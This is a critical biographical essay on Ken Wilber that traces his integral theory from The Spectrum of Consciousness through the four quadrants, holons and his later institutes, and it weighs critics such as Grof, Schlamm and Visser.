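# Ken Wilber: his career, his integral theory and his comments on artificial intelligence

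## The self-taught writer and The Spectrum of Consciousness, 1949 to 1991

Ken Wilber, born in Oklahoma City in 1949, is an American writer on psychology, religion and philosophy. He is known for integral theory, a framework meant to fit the findings of many disciplines and contemplative traditions into one scheme. He has worked on it for about fifty years and in some thirty books, almost entirely outside universities. Transpersonal psychologists, who study mystical experience, long regarded him as their leading theorist. Scholars of religion took less notice of him. Jakonen (2020) knew of no earlier dissertation on him in that field when writing *Ken Wilber as a Spiritual Innovator*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku.

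In the oldest part of his theory, Wilber holds that consciousness has levels, that people move up through them in a fixed order, and that the highest are the ones mystics describe. He began working this out in the early 1970s, as a graduate student and then a dishwasher in Lincoln, Nebraska.

### Leaving biochemistry

Wilber's father was a career air force officer, and the family moved often before settling in Nebraska. His parents thought their straight-A son would make a good doctor, and in 1967 he entered Duke University in North Carolina to prepare for medicine. According to Jakonen, he found the course materialistic and without deeper purpose. He went back to Nebraska to study biochemistry while teaching himself Eastern and Western philosophy, developmental psychology, mysticism and anthropology. In 1972 he took up Zen.

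Accounts differ on how far Wilber got in his formal studies. Wikipedia (2012) credited him with a bachelor's degree in chemistry and biology and a master's in biochemistry. Integral World's *The Biography of Ken Wilber*, on a website for critical discussion of his work, describes him as dropping out "with a major in biochemistry", while Nebraska Authors' *Ken Wilber* lists undergraduate studies and no degree. The best evidence comes from Wilber himself and from John White, who found him a publisher. In a 1997 introduction to his collected works, which Johnson (1999) copied to an internet discussion group in *Ken Wilber on Jung fallacy*, Wilber writes that he was about halfway through graduate school in the winter of 1972 and had left by late 1974. White, in his foreword to *The Spectrum of Consciousness*, recalls a student who in 1973 had nearly met every requirement for a doctorate except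 the dissertation. Wilber therefore reached doctoral study but left without the doctorate. His place in graduate school makes a bachelor's degree likely and a master's less so, though neither man mentions a bachelor's. His training was in biochemistry, and he had none in the fields he went on to write about.

Wilber composed his first book in his head, wrote it out by hand in three months in 1973, and spent another nine months getting it typed. He washed dishes at a restaurant to pay his half of the rent. White had already turned down Wilber's request for a research grant, because the institute White worked for had no money, but he agreed to offer the manuscript to publishers. White remembers thirty-three submissions, Wilber remembers "almost three dozen" rejections, and Jakonen counts about twenty. Quest Books, a theosophical press, published *The Spectrum of Consciousness* in 1977.

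### Bands of consciousness

The book had a ready audience in transpersonal psychology, which studies mystical and other experiences in which the sense of a separate self fades. According to a history on the website LILA, the field began in 1967, when Abraham Maslow, Stanislav Grof and a few colleagues met in Menlo Park, California. They wanted a psychology that included meditation, mystical states and the psychedelic experiences then common around them.

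Wilber's other starting point was the perennial philosophy, the view that the world's mystical traditions share one core truth about reality. He wanted a psychology consistent with it. Jakonen traces the philosophy's name to a 1540 treatise by the Vatican librarian Agostino Steuco; the novelist Aldous Huxley popularized it in the 1940s. In Wilber's version, Spirit exists and people can find it within themselves, but most live under an illusion of separateness. A path out of this illusion leads to direct experience of Spirit and to compassion for others.

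Wilber modeled his account of consciousness on the electromagnetic spectrum. Radio waves and X-rays seem different and require different instruments, but they are bands of one kind of radiation. He proposed that human identity is likewise one consciousness appearing in bands, each with its own boundary between self and not-self.

At the widest level, which Wilber calls Mind, there is no boundary, and nothing is other than oneself. At the Existential level, a person draws a line around the organism, identifying with body and mind together (a unity Wilber calls the "centaur") and treating the rest of the world as not-self. The Ego level adds a line between mind and body, so people feel that they *have* a body but *are* a mind. At the Shadow level, the narrowest, another line divides the mind itself, and a person identifies only with an acceptable self-image, the persona, and disowns whatever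 does not fit it. The scheme also has two transitional regions. In the Transpersonal bands, between Mind and the Existential level, the line around the organism starts to blur. In the Biosocial bands, between the Existential and Ego levels, language and social convention filter experience.

Wilber concluded from this that schools of therapy which seem to contradict one another are treating different boundaries. White gives the standard example of Freudians, who want to strengthen the ego, and Buddhists, who want to transcend it. On Wilber's account, both are right. Psychoanalysis helps someone whose persona has split from the shadow, but it has little to offer a person with a healthy ego who is troubled by what lies beyond it. That person is better served by Jungian therapy or a contemplative tradition.

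The spectrum is an attractive way to reconcile Freud and the Buddha. In *The spectrum of consciousness*, a review for the *Journal of Transpersonal Psychology*, Welwood (1977) called the book a must for anyone serious about the field. White went further and compared Wilber to Einstein. But the physical analogy is weaker than it looks. Physicists can place any radiation on the scale by measuring its wavelength, while Wilber had no comparable measure and assigned experiences and therapies to bands based on his reading and his own meditation. The reconciliation holds only if the bands are real and he has them in the right order, and within three years he had decided that part of the order was wrong.

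### From a spectrum to a sequence

The problem was Wilber's account of how a person comes to occupy a narrow band. He had followed what he later called the Romantic view, that infants begin in unconscious unity with the whole world, lose it as they grow up, and may regain it consciously through spiritual practice. On this view, growing up is a series of losses. In a chapter titled "The Great Filter", he had even treated language mainly as something that screens the child from the richness of its senses.

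When he read the research on child development, he could not make this work. Psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described growth as a series of stages, meaning lasting levels that people reach in a fixed order. Piaget found four in children's thinking, from handling objects to the abstract reasoning that appears at around age twelve. Kohlberg found six in moral judgement. Wilber (1981), in *Ontogenetic Development*, distinguished between the two. The abilities Piaget described accumulate, so someone who can reason abstractly still uses the senses, whereas Kohlberg's stages replace one another. A person who has reached the fifth stage gives perhaps a quarter of their answers from the fourth and almost none from the first three. Wilber compared this to Hawaii joining the United States, which left its mountains and rivers in place but ended its separate nationality. In his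 scheme, abilities likewise remain while the identities built on them are replaced.

*The Atman Project* (1980) turned the spectrum into such a sequence. Atman is the Hindu term for the true self, which is one with ultimate reality. Wilber held that people seek that unity at every stage and settle for substitutes. An "outward arc" runs from the newborn's undifferentiated awareness through language and the ego to the centaur. An "inward arc" continues through the "subtle" level of visions and archetypes and the formless "causal" level to union with the Absolute. *Up from Eden* (1981) applied the same order to human history. Its thesis, as Corey deVos describes it in *The Pre/Trans Fallacy*, written for Wilber's own organisation, is that eating the apple was a step up from an animal's fusion with nature to self-awareness.

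The two arcs are not equally well supported. Wilber took the lower levels from Piaget and other developmental psychologists, who could watch children and set them tasks. He took the higher ones largely from Hindu and Buddhist texts and their modern interpreters. He acknowledged that nearly everyone reaches abstract reasoning but nobody today goes on automatically to the levels above it. His tentative explanation was that humanity as a whole has so far evolved only to the level of reason, and that individuals must go further by their own effort. That might be so, but it also means that the evidence for the upper stages comes from a small, self-selected group whose teachers have told them what to expect, which makes a fixed order much harder to establish.

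### The infant and the meditator

The same revision produced Wilber's best-known idea, the pre/trans fallacy. This is his name for confusing what comes before rational thought with what he believes comes after it.

Wilber argues that a young infant and an experienced meditator are in different conditions, even though neither is reasoning or experiencing a separate self. The infant has not yet formed a self, so it does not tell its own body apart from its surroundings. The meditator, who reports that the boundary between observer and observed has disappeared, has already built a self and can speak, calculate and see things from another person's side. The meditator keeps all of this while no longer identifying with the self alone. Wilber also argues that the infant has merged only with what it can sense and touch, not with the whole world, since logic, poetry and commerce do not yet exist for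 it.

People can make the mistake in either direction. Wilber accused Freud of reductionism for explaining mystical union as a return to infancy, and Jung of the opposite error, elevationism. In *Ken Wilber's Spectrum Model* (2001), Schlamm, a scholar of religion, explains that on Wilber's reading, Jung mistook infantile fusion for formless mysticism, magical thinking for nature mysticism, and the images of myth for true archetypes.

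In the introduction that Johnson copied, Wilber wrote that he had committed the fallacy himself in *The Spectrum of Consciousness*, the book that made his name, and in its popular successor, *No Boundary* (1979). He said these were the only two of his sixteen books that he would stop recommending. He still stood by the general idea of a spectrum and its fit with the perennial philosophy.

The logical point seems sound, since two conditions can lack the same thing and have little else in common. But a Freudian could accept the distinction and still hold that nothing belongs in the "trans" category. The distinction also leaves open whether returning to an earlier state might sometimes help a person develop. The psychologist Michael Washburn thought so, and described a spiral in which the ego returns to what it repressed in early life on its way to something higher. Schlamm defends Jung on similar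 lines, arguing that Jung mapped a different path from Wilber's, through the union of opposites.

### Grof and the missing nine months

Stanislav Grof, a psychiatrist and a founder of transpersonal psychology, criticized Wilber's work on the basis of clinical experience, which Wilber lacked. Grof had spent about two decades on research with LSD and another two on "holotropic breathwork", a therapy that uses fast breathing and music. He first published his criticism in 1985 and expanded it in the essay *Ken Wilber's Spectrum Psychology*, reprinted as Grof (2016).

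Grof complained that Wilber had left out birth. Wilber follows the Tibetan Book of the Dead in describing consciousness descending into matter, but he ends the descent at conception and starts the ascent with the newborn. Grof found it astonishing that such a careful system should skip nine months of development and a dangerous delivery. The omission mattered to him because his patients often seemed to relive their births, and saw images of hell, death and rebirth as they did so. If mystical experience comes mixed with memories of birth, Wilber cannot place the two at opposite ends of a line of development.

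Wilber answered Grof in the notes to a 1995 book. He added a new stage at the bottom of his sequence, "fulcrum 0", which ran from the womb through the struggle of birth to the newborn's recovery, and he called the evidence for it "controversial". He said the two maps ran in different directions because Grof's patients were having temporary experiences, which Wilber calls states, and had entered the transpersonal realm by the "backdoor". His own map gave the order in which people come to live at a level permanently. Grof replied that a threat to life is fundamentally different from learning to speak, and that the patterns he described were experiences of adults in therapy, which Wilber could not reduce to a stage of infancy.

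Each man seems right about the other's weak point. "Controversial" was a fair word. Grof reported that some details could be checked against birth records, but people who have taken LSD or breathed hard for hours, with a therapist who expects birth to come up, are unreliable witnesses to their own birth. Wilber's theory did have a gap, though, and he filled it only when challenged. His distinction between states and stages is reasonable, but if any mystical experience that arrives out of order counts as a mere state, it becomes difficult to say what would count as evidence against the order.

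### One mystical core, or several

More broadly, most scholars of religion now doubt the perennial philosophy's claim that religions share a common core. They hold that a mystic's language, training and beliefs shape the experience from the start, so a Christian and a Buddhist are not simply describing the same experience in different words.

Schlamm makes a more specific case, using a classification by Andrew Rawlinson, who studied Western teachers in Eastern traditions. Rawlinson asks whether the source of liberation lies within oneself ("Cool") or in something other and overwhelming ("Hot"), and whether the path has steps ("Structured") or everything is already available ("Unstructured"). Wilber's model is Cool and Structured, so it suits some Hindu and Buddhist schools and distorts others. For Teresa of Ávila or a Sufi, the goal is to love a God who is not oneself, but Wilber's sequence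 treats deity mysticism as a stage on the way to formless mysticism. This makes it difficult to defend his claim that he marginalizes no tradition.

The charge about Unstructured paths is a little less secure, because the last chapter of *The Spectrum of Consciousness* teaches that the enlightened mind is "always already" present. Wilber has called this probably the most recurrent theme of his work. He believes both that there is a ladder to enlightenment and that enlightenment was never absent, but he uses only the ladder to rank traditions.

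Wilber rejects the scholars' emphasis on context as relativism. His fuller answer, which Jakonen sets out, is a "neoperennial" philosophy. He argues that the core truth has no form, so contemplatives can experience it but no doctrine can capture it. In his view, the forms in which people express it change and improve as knowledge grows. He therefore disagrees with older perennialists, who placed the golden age in the past. This answers the complaint that perennialism is hostile to science and modern life well, but it answers Schlamm less well. If no statement can capture the core, agreement between traditions cannot support it any more than disagreement can refute it. Wilber also still needs a reason to rank the formless experience above the encounter with God.

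Wilber helped launch the journal *ReVision* in 1978 and served as its editor-in-chief. He gave up lecturing early on to write, and published books almost every year into the mid-1980s. In 1983 he married Treya Killam, who soon afterwards learned that she had breast cancer, and he put most of his work aside to care for her. Apart from two joint volumes, in 1986 and 1987, he published no new book between 1984 and 1991. She died in January 1989. His next book, *Grace and Grit* (1991), is his account of those years.

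## Sex, Ecology, Spirituality and A Theory of Everything: the four-quadrant theory, 1995 to 2000

After *Grace and Grit*, Wilber published no new book until the 831-page *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995), which he planned as the first of three volumes. *A Critical Appreciation of Ken Wilber's Critique of Eco-Holism* describes the book as his first serious treatment of the ecological crisis. Wilber asks why people are destroying the Earth while trying to improve their own condition, and his answer draws on physics, biology, sociology and the history of religion. Tricycle's review admired the grid inside the covers as an "outrageous intellectual mandala", while Publishers Weekly thought he had tried too hard to fit everything in.

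Readers date integral theory proper from *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*. *An Overview of Integral Theory* notes that Wilber introduced his four quadrants in this book and began calling his approach "integral" only afterwards. His earlier books ranked levels of consciousness, in individuals and in history. He now placed those levels inside a larger scheme that also included brains, languages and economies.

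### Holons and their insides

The basic unit of the scheme is the holon, Arthur Koestler's word for something that is a whole in itself and also a part of a larger whole. An atom is a whole atom and part of a molecule, which may be part of a cell. Wilber set out the rules that holons follow in about twenty "tenets", which Integral World's *The Twenty Tenets* reproduces. (Readers who counted got other totals. Wilber replied that there were nineteen or twenty-two, depending on the method, and that nothing was sacred about twenty.)

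The most important tenet is that each new holon "transcends but includes" its predecessor. A cell contains molecules and also does things that no molecule can do, such as reproduce. To tell which of two kinds of holon is higher, Wilber imagines destroying one of them. If the other could then no longer exist, it is the higher one. Without molecules there would be no cells, but there would still be atoms. He adds that higher holons have more "depth", meaning more levels within them, and less "span", meaning there are fewer of them.

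Wilber relies heavily on the test in his ecology. In *The Real World*, a chapter of *A Theory of Everything* (2000), he argues that living nature is part of the realm of mind, and not the other way round, because destroying nature would destroy all human minds, while nature would survive without us. He seems to confuse depending on something with containing it. Human minds would not survive the loss of the Sun either, but the Sun is not part of anyone's mind. The ecologist Stan Rowe thought the problem went deeper, and that Wilber had based his whole system on an idea taken uncritically from Koestler.

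Wilber also claims that every holon has an inside as well as an outside. Wilber (1997), in *An Integral Theory of Consciousness*, pairs the two step by step. Sensation, perception, impulse, image, symbol and concept appear on the inside as bodies and nervous systems grow more complex on the outside. At the lowest level, he pairs the atom with prehension, Alfred North Whitehead's term for a minimal kind of awareness. In Wilber's view, a cow has more awareness than a tree and an ape has more than a cow, but he sees no point on the way down below which awareness is absent.

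Wilber concedes that most scientists find awareness in atoms "a bit much", and tells readers that they can decide for themselves how far down awareness goes without much affecting his main points. That is true of his points about people, but a reader who limits awareness to animals with nervous systems has given up the claim that *every* holon has an interior. His argument for extending it further is weak. He says that exteriors make no sense without interiors, but a physicist describing an atom would have no reason to accept that.

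### The four quadrants

Wilber says he compared more than two hundred developmental sequences, from stellar physics to meditation manuals, and found that they fell into four groups, which he calls quadrants. Each sequence described either the inside or the outside of individuals or collectives. He gives each quadrant its own kind of language and its own test of whether a claim is valid.

| Quadrant | What it covers | Language | Test of validity |
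|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Left: inside of the individual | Thoughts, feelings, intentions | "I" | Truthfulness: is the speaker sincere? |
| Upper Right: outside of the individual | Body, brain, behavior | "It" | Truth: does the statement match the facts? |
| Lower Left: inside of the group | Shared meanings and values | "We" | Justness: is it right or appropriate, on terms people can share? |
| Lower Right: outside of the group | Technology, economy, institutions | "It" | Functional fit: do the parts work together as a system? |

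In *A Brief History of Everything* (1996), Wilber illustrates the four quadrants with someone who thinks of going to the grocery store. The person experiences the thought, perhaps with a picture of an empty fridge (Upper Left). At the same time the brain changes in ways that instruments could record, and soon the person is looking for the car keys (Upper Right). The thought makes sense only to someone who has grown up with a language and with ideas such as buying and owning (Lower Left). It also presupposes a store, a road and a wage (Lower Right). Wilber holds that each quadrant affects the others. Sloww's *The Origin of Integral Theory* quotes a passage in which he says that the social system influences the culture, the culture limits what an individual can think, and the thought registers in the brain.

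The four tests also check different things in this example. Suppose the shopper says, "I'm going because we're out of milk." Opening the fridge shows whether there is milk, but not whether the shopper is being honest about the motive, whether it is fair that the same person always goes, or whether the store's suppliers can keep it stocked. This distinction is the most useful part of the theory, because people do argue past one another by answering a question about fairness with a fact about brains or markets. The test for the Upper Left is the weakest of the four, because someone can sincerely believe they are going out for milk when they are really bored. Wilber partly allows for this by treating repression as lying to oneself, but people can also be mistaken about their own minds without lying to themselves.

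The theory has three more elements besides quadrants and levels. *Lines* are separate strands of development, such as reasoning and moral judgement, which can progress at different speeds in one person. *States* are temporary conditions such as dreaming or meditative absorption. *Types* are differences of style that are not ranked. Wilber calls the whole theory AQAL (pronounced "ah-qwal"), short for all quadrants, all levels, all lines, all states and all types. The additions make the theory more realistic, since a brilliant engineer can be morally immature, but they also make it harder to refute. If someone at a supposedly high level behaves badly, an integral theorist can say that another line lagged behind.

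### Holons, artefacts and heaps

A watch has parts and can itself be part of a collection, so it would seem to be a holon by Koestler's definition. Wilber claims that all holons have insides but denies that a watch has one, so he needs a narrower definition.

The most detailed account of it comes from a business consultant who discussed the matter with Wilber for many hours. Kofman, in *Holons, Heaps and Artifacts*, says that Wilber had stated the ideas in several places but never organized them in a single text. He warns that his own version does not necessarily represent Wilber's position. He distinguishes four kinds of thing:

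- An *individual holon*, such as an atom, a cell or a person, has agency and an awareness of its own.
- A *social holon*, such as an ant colony or a company, is a group whose members share patterns of interaction. It has no single "I".
- An *artefact*, such as a car, a spider's web or an anthill, gets its structure and function from the holon that made it. It has no awareness.
- A *heap*, such as a puddle or a sand dune, is a pile with no organizing pattern. It has no awareness either.

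On this account, a rock's atoms have prehension but the rock itself does not. Bricks, walls and buildings form a series of parts and wholes, but the series contains only artefacts. A robotic assembly line that makes other machines is still an artefact, and so are its products, because their pattern comes from the people who designed the line. Kofman also objects to treating a human and a computer as parts of one larger "workstation", since that reduces the person to a component. He similarly argues that citizens are members of a state, not parts of it. If they were parts, as cells are parts of a body, rulers could remove them as a surgeon removes a tumor. Mark Edwards, writing on Integral World, agrees that combining individuals and groups in one hierarchy is a common and serious error.

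Wilber's own usage was looser. His first tenet says that reality is composed of holons, and elsewhere in *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* his examples include letters, words and mathematical sets, all of which Kofman classes as artefacts. Gerry Goddard writes in *Further thoughts on holons, heaps and artifacts* that the distinction between holons and heaps was clear from 1995 onward, but that the one between holons and artefacts caused some confusion. deVos's entry *holon*, in the glossary of Wilber's organisation, still counts artefacts and heaps as holons in a loose sense.

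The narrower definition is circular. If a holon must have an inside, then calling something an artefact assumes that it has no inside and cannot prove it. Kofman offers a second criterion, that an artefact's organization comes from its maker, but he sets aside "hybrids" such as engineered bacteria, which would test it. People have redesigned these bacteria, yet in Wilber's scheme they presumably still have whatever awareness bacteria have. The origin of a thing's organization therefore does not always show whether it has an inside. This difficulty matters for Wilber's later remarks about computers.

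### Science with a wider scope

Wilber wrote two shorter books for people who would not read the 831 pages of *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*. *A Brief History of Everything* covers much of the same material as a conversation between Wilber and an unnamed questioner. *The Marriage of Sense and Soul* (1998) applies the theory to the conflict between science and religion.

In both books, Wilber argues that the modern world began well by separating art, morals and science, so that a bishop could no longer overrule an astronomer. But science then became so successful that many people took its objects to be the only real ones, and treated thoughts and values as by-products of matter. Wilber calls the result "flatland". He says much ecological thinking makes the same mistake, because it sees the web of living things only from the outside.

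His remedy is to widen the definition of science. "Narrow" science studies the two right-hand quadrants. "Broad" science is any inquiry that follows three steps, which he also sets out in the 1997 paper. The first is an instruction, such as to learn to stain cells and look through a microscope to find out whether a cell has a nucleus. The second is the experience or data that the instruction produces. In the third, other people who have carried out the first two steps confirm or reject the result. Wilber argues that *Hamlet* scholars follow these steps, since competent readers would reject the theory that the play is about the joys of war. He argues that Zen Buddhists also follow them, because they sit in meditation, have an experience and submit it to teachers who have done the same.

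This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only what instruments measure can count as evidence, but it gives religion less support than Wilber wants. The three steps can show that a practice reliably produces a certain experience, but not that the experience reveals the ultimate nature of reality. Agreement among people who have taken the same drug wouldn't show that either. The judges are also less independent than in biology. A chemist who has never used a microscope can test a prediction about cells by other means, while a Zen teacher has usually spent years learning what counts as a correct experience from the tradition whose claims are being tested.

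### Colors, politics and management

In *A Theory of Everything* (2000), Wilber described his levels in the popular vocabulary of Spiral Dynamics, a model of value systems that Don Beck and Christopher Cowan published in 1996, building on the work of the psychologist Clare Graves. The model gives each system a color. Beige stands for survival, purple for tribal magic, red for power, blue for order and obedience, orange for reason and achievement, and green for pluralism and equality. These six make up the "first tier", whose members tend to think that their own values are the only sensible ones. People in the "second tier" (yellow and turquoise), where Wilber places integral thinking, can see a use for all the systems.

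He applies the model to politics in *The Real World*. He says liberals believe in exterior causes and conservatives in interior ones, so liberals blame poverty on society and conservatives blame it on the poor person's character. He sees conservatism, which rests on the blue level, as a healthy version of a lower level, and liberalism, which rests on orange and its universal rights, as "a sick version of a higher level". He considers liberalism sick because liberals deny that some interior stages are higher than others, and so deny the development that produced liberalism. An integral politics would attend to both kinds of cause and try to keep every level healthy without pushing everyone to the top.

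Wilber reports that he and his colleagues worked with advisers to Bill Clinton, Al Gore, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. Salon's *You are the river* (2008) says that Clinton and Gore praised his books, which is some evidence that they were interested in his work but doesn't show that it influenced policy. His division of left and right by whether they emphasize exterior or interior causes is too neat. Conservative economists often explain poverty by the incentives that welfare programs create, an exterior cause, and liberals have long worried about prejudice, an interior one.

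A more serious problem is that the colors can be used to dismiss critics without answering them. Wilber and Beck coined the phrase "Mean Green Meme" for what they saw as the unhealthy side of green, which they associated with postmodernism and political correctness. Beck said they wanted to "shame it a bit". Natasha Todorovic, Cowan's business partner, objected that the label discredits a person before the debate has begun. She seems right. Anyone who rejects ranking people by stages can expect to be told that this is a typical green view, which lets the theory's supporters place themselves a tier above their critics.

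Wilber's main business example is a paper by Daryl Paulson, who matches four approaches to management with the quadrants. Theory X deals with individual behavior, Theory Y with psychology, cultural management with an organization's shared values, and systems management with its structure. Paulson concludes that managers need all four. Wilber also mentions leadership seminars that one firm had given at dozens of large companies. This shows that managers bought the seminars, but he does not compare companies that used the model with companies that did not.

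Late in the chapter, Wilber warns about technology. He argues that inventing a bomb takes a high level of reasoning, but people at any level can use it once it exists. He lists artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the new dangers, and discusses an April 2000 article in which Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, suggested that such technologies might end the human species. Joy favored giving up some kinds of research. Wilber thinks some legal limits will be necessary but will fail without a growth in wisdom, and he estimates that less than 30 percent of the world's people have reached a stage of universal concern. He calls the task "impossibly difficult" and does not say how to carry it out in time.

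### Does evolution have a direction?

The subtitle of *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* is *The Spirit of Evolution*, and Wilber means it literally. In the last of the numbered tenets, he says that evolution has a direction, towards more complexity, organization and "telos", or purpose. In *A Brief History*, he writes of a "creative drive to greater depth" and describes evolution as Spirit in action.

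Biologists accept that the most complex organisms today are more complex than those of three billion years ago, but they object to explaining this by a drive towards complexity. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began about as simple as it could be, so even aimless variation could spread only towards greater complexity. We would then expect a few lineages to become much more complex, most life to stay bacterial, and some lineages, such as many parasites, to become simpler again, which is what we find. This also fits Wilber's own rule that greater depth goes with less span, so the pattern he points to gives no reason to prefer his explanation.

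Wilber argued that natural selection was not enough. In *A Brief History*, he wrote that half a wing is no use for running or flying, so turning a leg into a wing would take perhaps a hundred simultaneous mutations in one animal and also in a mate. David Lane, a philosophy teacher, attacked the passage soon after it appeared. Frank Visser, who founded Integral World in 1997 and published a book on Wilber in 2003, has pressed the point for many years. Both say that biologists don't think wings evolved this way. Selection preserves small changes one at a time if each gives some advantage, and feathered forelimbs can help an animal keep warm, balance or glide long before it can fly.

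Wilber replied on his website in 2007 that he had meant the wing as a metaphor for the way new things emerge, not as a model of how one evolved, and that he knew selection carries earlier gains forward. He still thought chance and selection could not explain how the universe got from dirt to Shakespeare. He argued that the universe is slightly tilted towards self-organization, citing the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the biologist Stuart Kauffman in support.

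The original passage, with its count of mutations, does not read like a metaphor. If it was one, Wilber has withdrawn his only specific biological argument for a drive in evolution. Self-organization is a respectable idea, but Prigogine and Kauffman use it for processes that follow from chemistry and mathematics, and someone could accept all their findings without believing in Spirit. Jeff Meyerhoff, in *Holarchy*, a chapter of his book-length critique, similarly finds that the sciences of complexity do not contain the generalizations Wilber needs. Wilber is left with a religious interpretation of evolution that is consistent with the evidence but not supported by it.

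### What the quadrants explain

Wilber uses the quadrants to sort things, and he also says that they correlate. In his theory, wherever there is a limbic system (a set of brain structures involved in emotion), there are also impulses, a group or family, and a shared emotional world. He says each quadrant "causes, and is caused by, the others".

The philosopher David Chalmers had recently proposed that conscious experience is a basic feature of the world, and that science should look for laws stating which physical systems have which experiences. Wilber welcomed the idea and replied that things have four basic aspects rather than two, but he supplied no such laws. The pairings on his chart come from neuroscience and psychology, and putting them side by side does not explain why a limbic system should feel like anything. The claim that everything influences everything else also explains little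 unless we know how strongly and under what conditions.

In practice, Wilber may not treat the quadrants as equals either. In another essay on Integral World, Edwards complains that for Wilber all real development happens on the inside, while bodies and behavior merely correspond to it. As evidence, he says Wilber never offers a spectrum of behavioral development to match his spectrum of consciousness.

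Medicine shows both the uses and the limits of the quadrants. In *The Real World*, Wilber asks doctors to consider a patient's state of mind, the family's attitudes and the insurance policy as well as the tumor. This is good advice, and a hospital could use the quadrants as a checklist. He also says that studies consistently show longer survival among cancer patients in support groups. A small trial published in 1989 had found this in women with advanced breast cancer, but larger trials later did not, although the groups did relieve some patients' distress. A doctor could not have used the quadrants to predict whether support groups would prolong survival.

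## Integral Institute, Integral Life and the later books, 1998 to 2026

While preparing *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*, Wilber met only three people in three years, according to Jakonen. About a decade later he was president of an institute that ran seminars, offered consulting and was about to start a journal.

### From meetings to seminars

Wilber founded Integral Institute as a think tank to apply integral theory to public problems. Sources date its founding to 1997, 1998 or 2000. Penguin gives 2000 in an author biography, while SourceWatch's page on Wilber gives 1998 and cites the Institute's website. SourceWatch's *Integral Institute* quotes the Institute's account of its history, which begins with philanthropists in the late 1990s. The best date is therefore 1998, and 2000 may be the date of a public launch.

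*A Message from Ken Wilber* describes the first phase as a series of meetings of some 400 thinkers in thirteen branches, such as integral medicine, law and ecology. Some took place in Wilber's Denver loft. The founding members of the psychology branch alone included the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan, the neuroscientist Francisco Varela and David Chalmers, according to its member list. The list shows that serious researchers were willing to talk to Wilber, but it doesn't show that they accepted his theory.

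Wilber says the branches often graded the existing integral work in their own fields, and that no field ever got better than a D. He concluded that more meetings would only spread poor methods, so he set up teams of five to twelve people to produce books, training and consulting services. After about eighteen months, the Institute began offering these to the public.

A former associate who had spent months writing philosophy for the Institute complained on Integral World that the supposed think tank was really a company selling DVDs, expensive seminars and paid access to Wilber. The Institute did turn to selling things, but Wilber announced the change, and it doesn't seem to have made him rich. The Institute's accounts for the year to August 2006 showed no payments to him or the other officers, and no employee earning $50,000 or more.

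### The academic side

Sean Esbjörn-Hargens did much to give the movement an academic form. He was an editor of the Institute's peer-reviewed *Journal of Integral Theory and Practice*, which ran from 2006 to 2015, and he arranged a series of books with the State University of New York Press (SUNY). The series began in 2010 with a guide to psychotherapy, and later volumes covered subjects such as conflict resolution and jazz improvisation. Two private institutions in California, John F. Kennedy University and the California Institute of Integral Studies, taught integral theory. Jakonen also lists dissertations based on the theory at the University of Calgary from 2002 to 2017.

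John F. Kennedy University hosted the first Integral Theory Conference in August 2008. A participant writing on Integral World remembered it as the community's coming of age. Three more conferences followed, the last in 2015, and a European series began in 2014.

In *The State of Integral*, Wilber told Volckmann (2010) that the journal had published applications of the model in at least 37 disciplines, and that this showed the model worked. The applications show that people in many fields could sort their material into the quadrants. To show that the model worked, those people would also have had to find something that others in their fields had missed, or get better results.

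Most of this academic work has since ended or shrunk. The journal and the American conferences stopped in 2015, and John F. Kennedy University has closed. Jakonen calls the Institute "fairly short-lived". Wilber still speaks of it as active, and said in February 2026 that it had formed a new branch to work on AI.

### Integral Life and the Institute of Applied Metatheory

Wilber and Robb Smith founded Integral Life, a media and membership company, in 2007. Smith became its chief executive and also ran the Institute. The company was meant to serve individual followers while the Institute concentrated on scholars and donors. The company has lasted better than the Institute. Integral Life's *Who is Ken Wilber?* offers members a video biography of him that runs over fourteen hours, and advertises a course called Full Spectrum Mindfulness. Corey deVos, who joined the staff in 2003, edits and produces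 the company's material and hosts *The Ken Show* with Wilber. He has probably done more than anyone else to keep the theory in front of the public since Wilber's health declined.

Smith also founded the Institute of Applied Metatheory (a metatheory is a theory of how other theories fit together). Integral Life's *Explore Integrative Metatheories* describes several of its projects. One is Context, AI software for thinking through problems using metatheories. A consultant has tried it in redesigning a leadership program for the YMCA of San Francisco. The institute has also presented the Cultural Complexity Index, with which Brendan Graham Dempsey tries to measure the complexity of thought in historical texts. The index could be valuable because Wilber based his stages of history mainly on his reading. If raters scored texts for complexity without knowing their dates, researchers could check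 whether the stages appear in the order he gives.

Smith's institute treats integral theory as one framework among several, alongside critical realism and metamodernism, a movement that also uses stages of development. Wilber, however, listed metamodernism among the "rip offs" of his work in an interview with the Spanish psychologist Raquel Torrent, *Ken Wilber 2026 interviewed by Raquel Torrent* (Torrent, 2026).

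### Spirituality without metaphysics

*Integral Spirituality* (2006) is Wilber's main book from the Institute's most active years. He developed it from a draft he presented in 2005 at the launch of the Integral Spiritual Center, a branch of the Institute for teachers from different religions.

The book addresses a problem that all these teachers faced. Religions have traditionally described heavens, planes of being or archetypes that exist whether or not anyone knows about them. Philosophers since Kant have asked how anyone could know that, and postmodern writers have added that what people find depends partly on their culture. Wilber accepts both criticisms. By 2006 he was saying that he had stopped identifying with the perennial philosophy more than fifteen years earlier, and that he accepted its conclusions only where he could rebuild them without the old metaphysics.

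He calls his replacement "integral post-metaphysics". Under it, anyone who says that something exists must explain how, and from what stage and perspective, a person could find it. Wilber calls this location a "Kosmic address". For example, a dog or a toddler cannot work with the square root of minus one, but someone who can reason abstractly and has studied algebra can. Wilber thinks people who have done the necessary meditation can likewise find the "emptiness" that Buddhists describe. He now treats the stages as habits that became fixed as more and more people developed in the same way, rather than as rungs that were always there.

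This is a real improvement on asking people to believe in invisible planes, and it gives a meditator a fair answer to a critic who has never tried meditating. But being findable at an address is a weak kind of existence. Wilber accepts that Santa Claus exists in the world of young children, and a Christian who prays to God presumably hopes that God exists in a stronger sense. The comparison with mathematics is also too generous, since engineers use the square root of minus one to design circuits that work for people who have never heard of it.

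Wilber does not follow the rule himself. He had set out to avoid claims about what underlies everything, but in the 2026 interview he described waking up as becoming one with "the infinite ground" of all beings.

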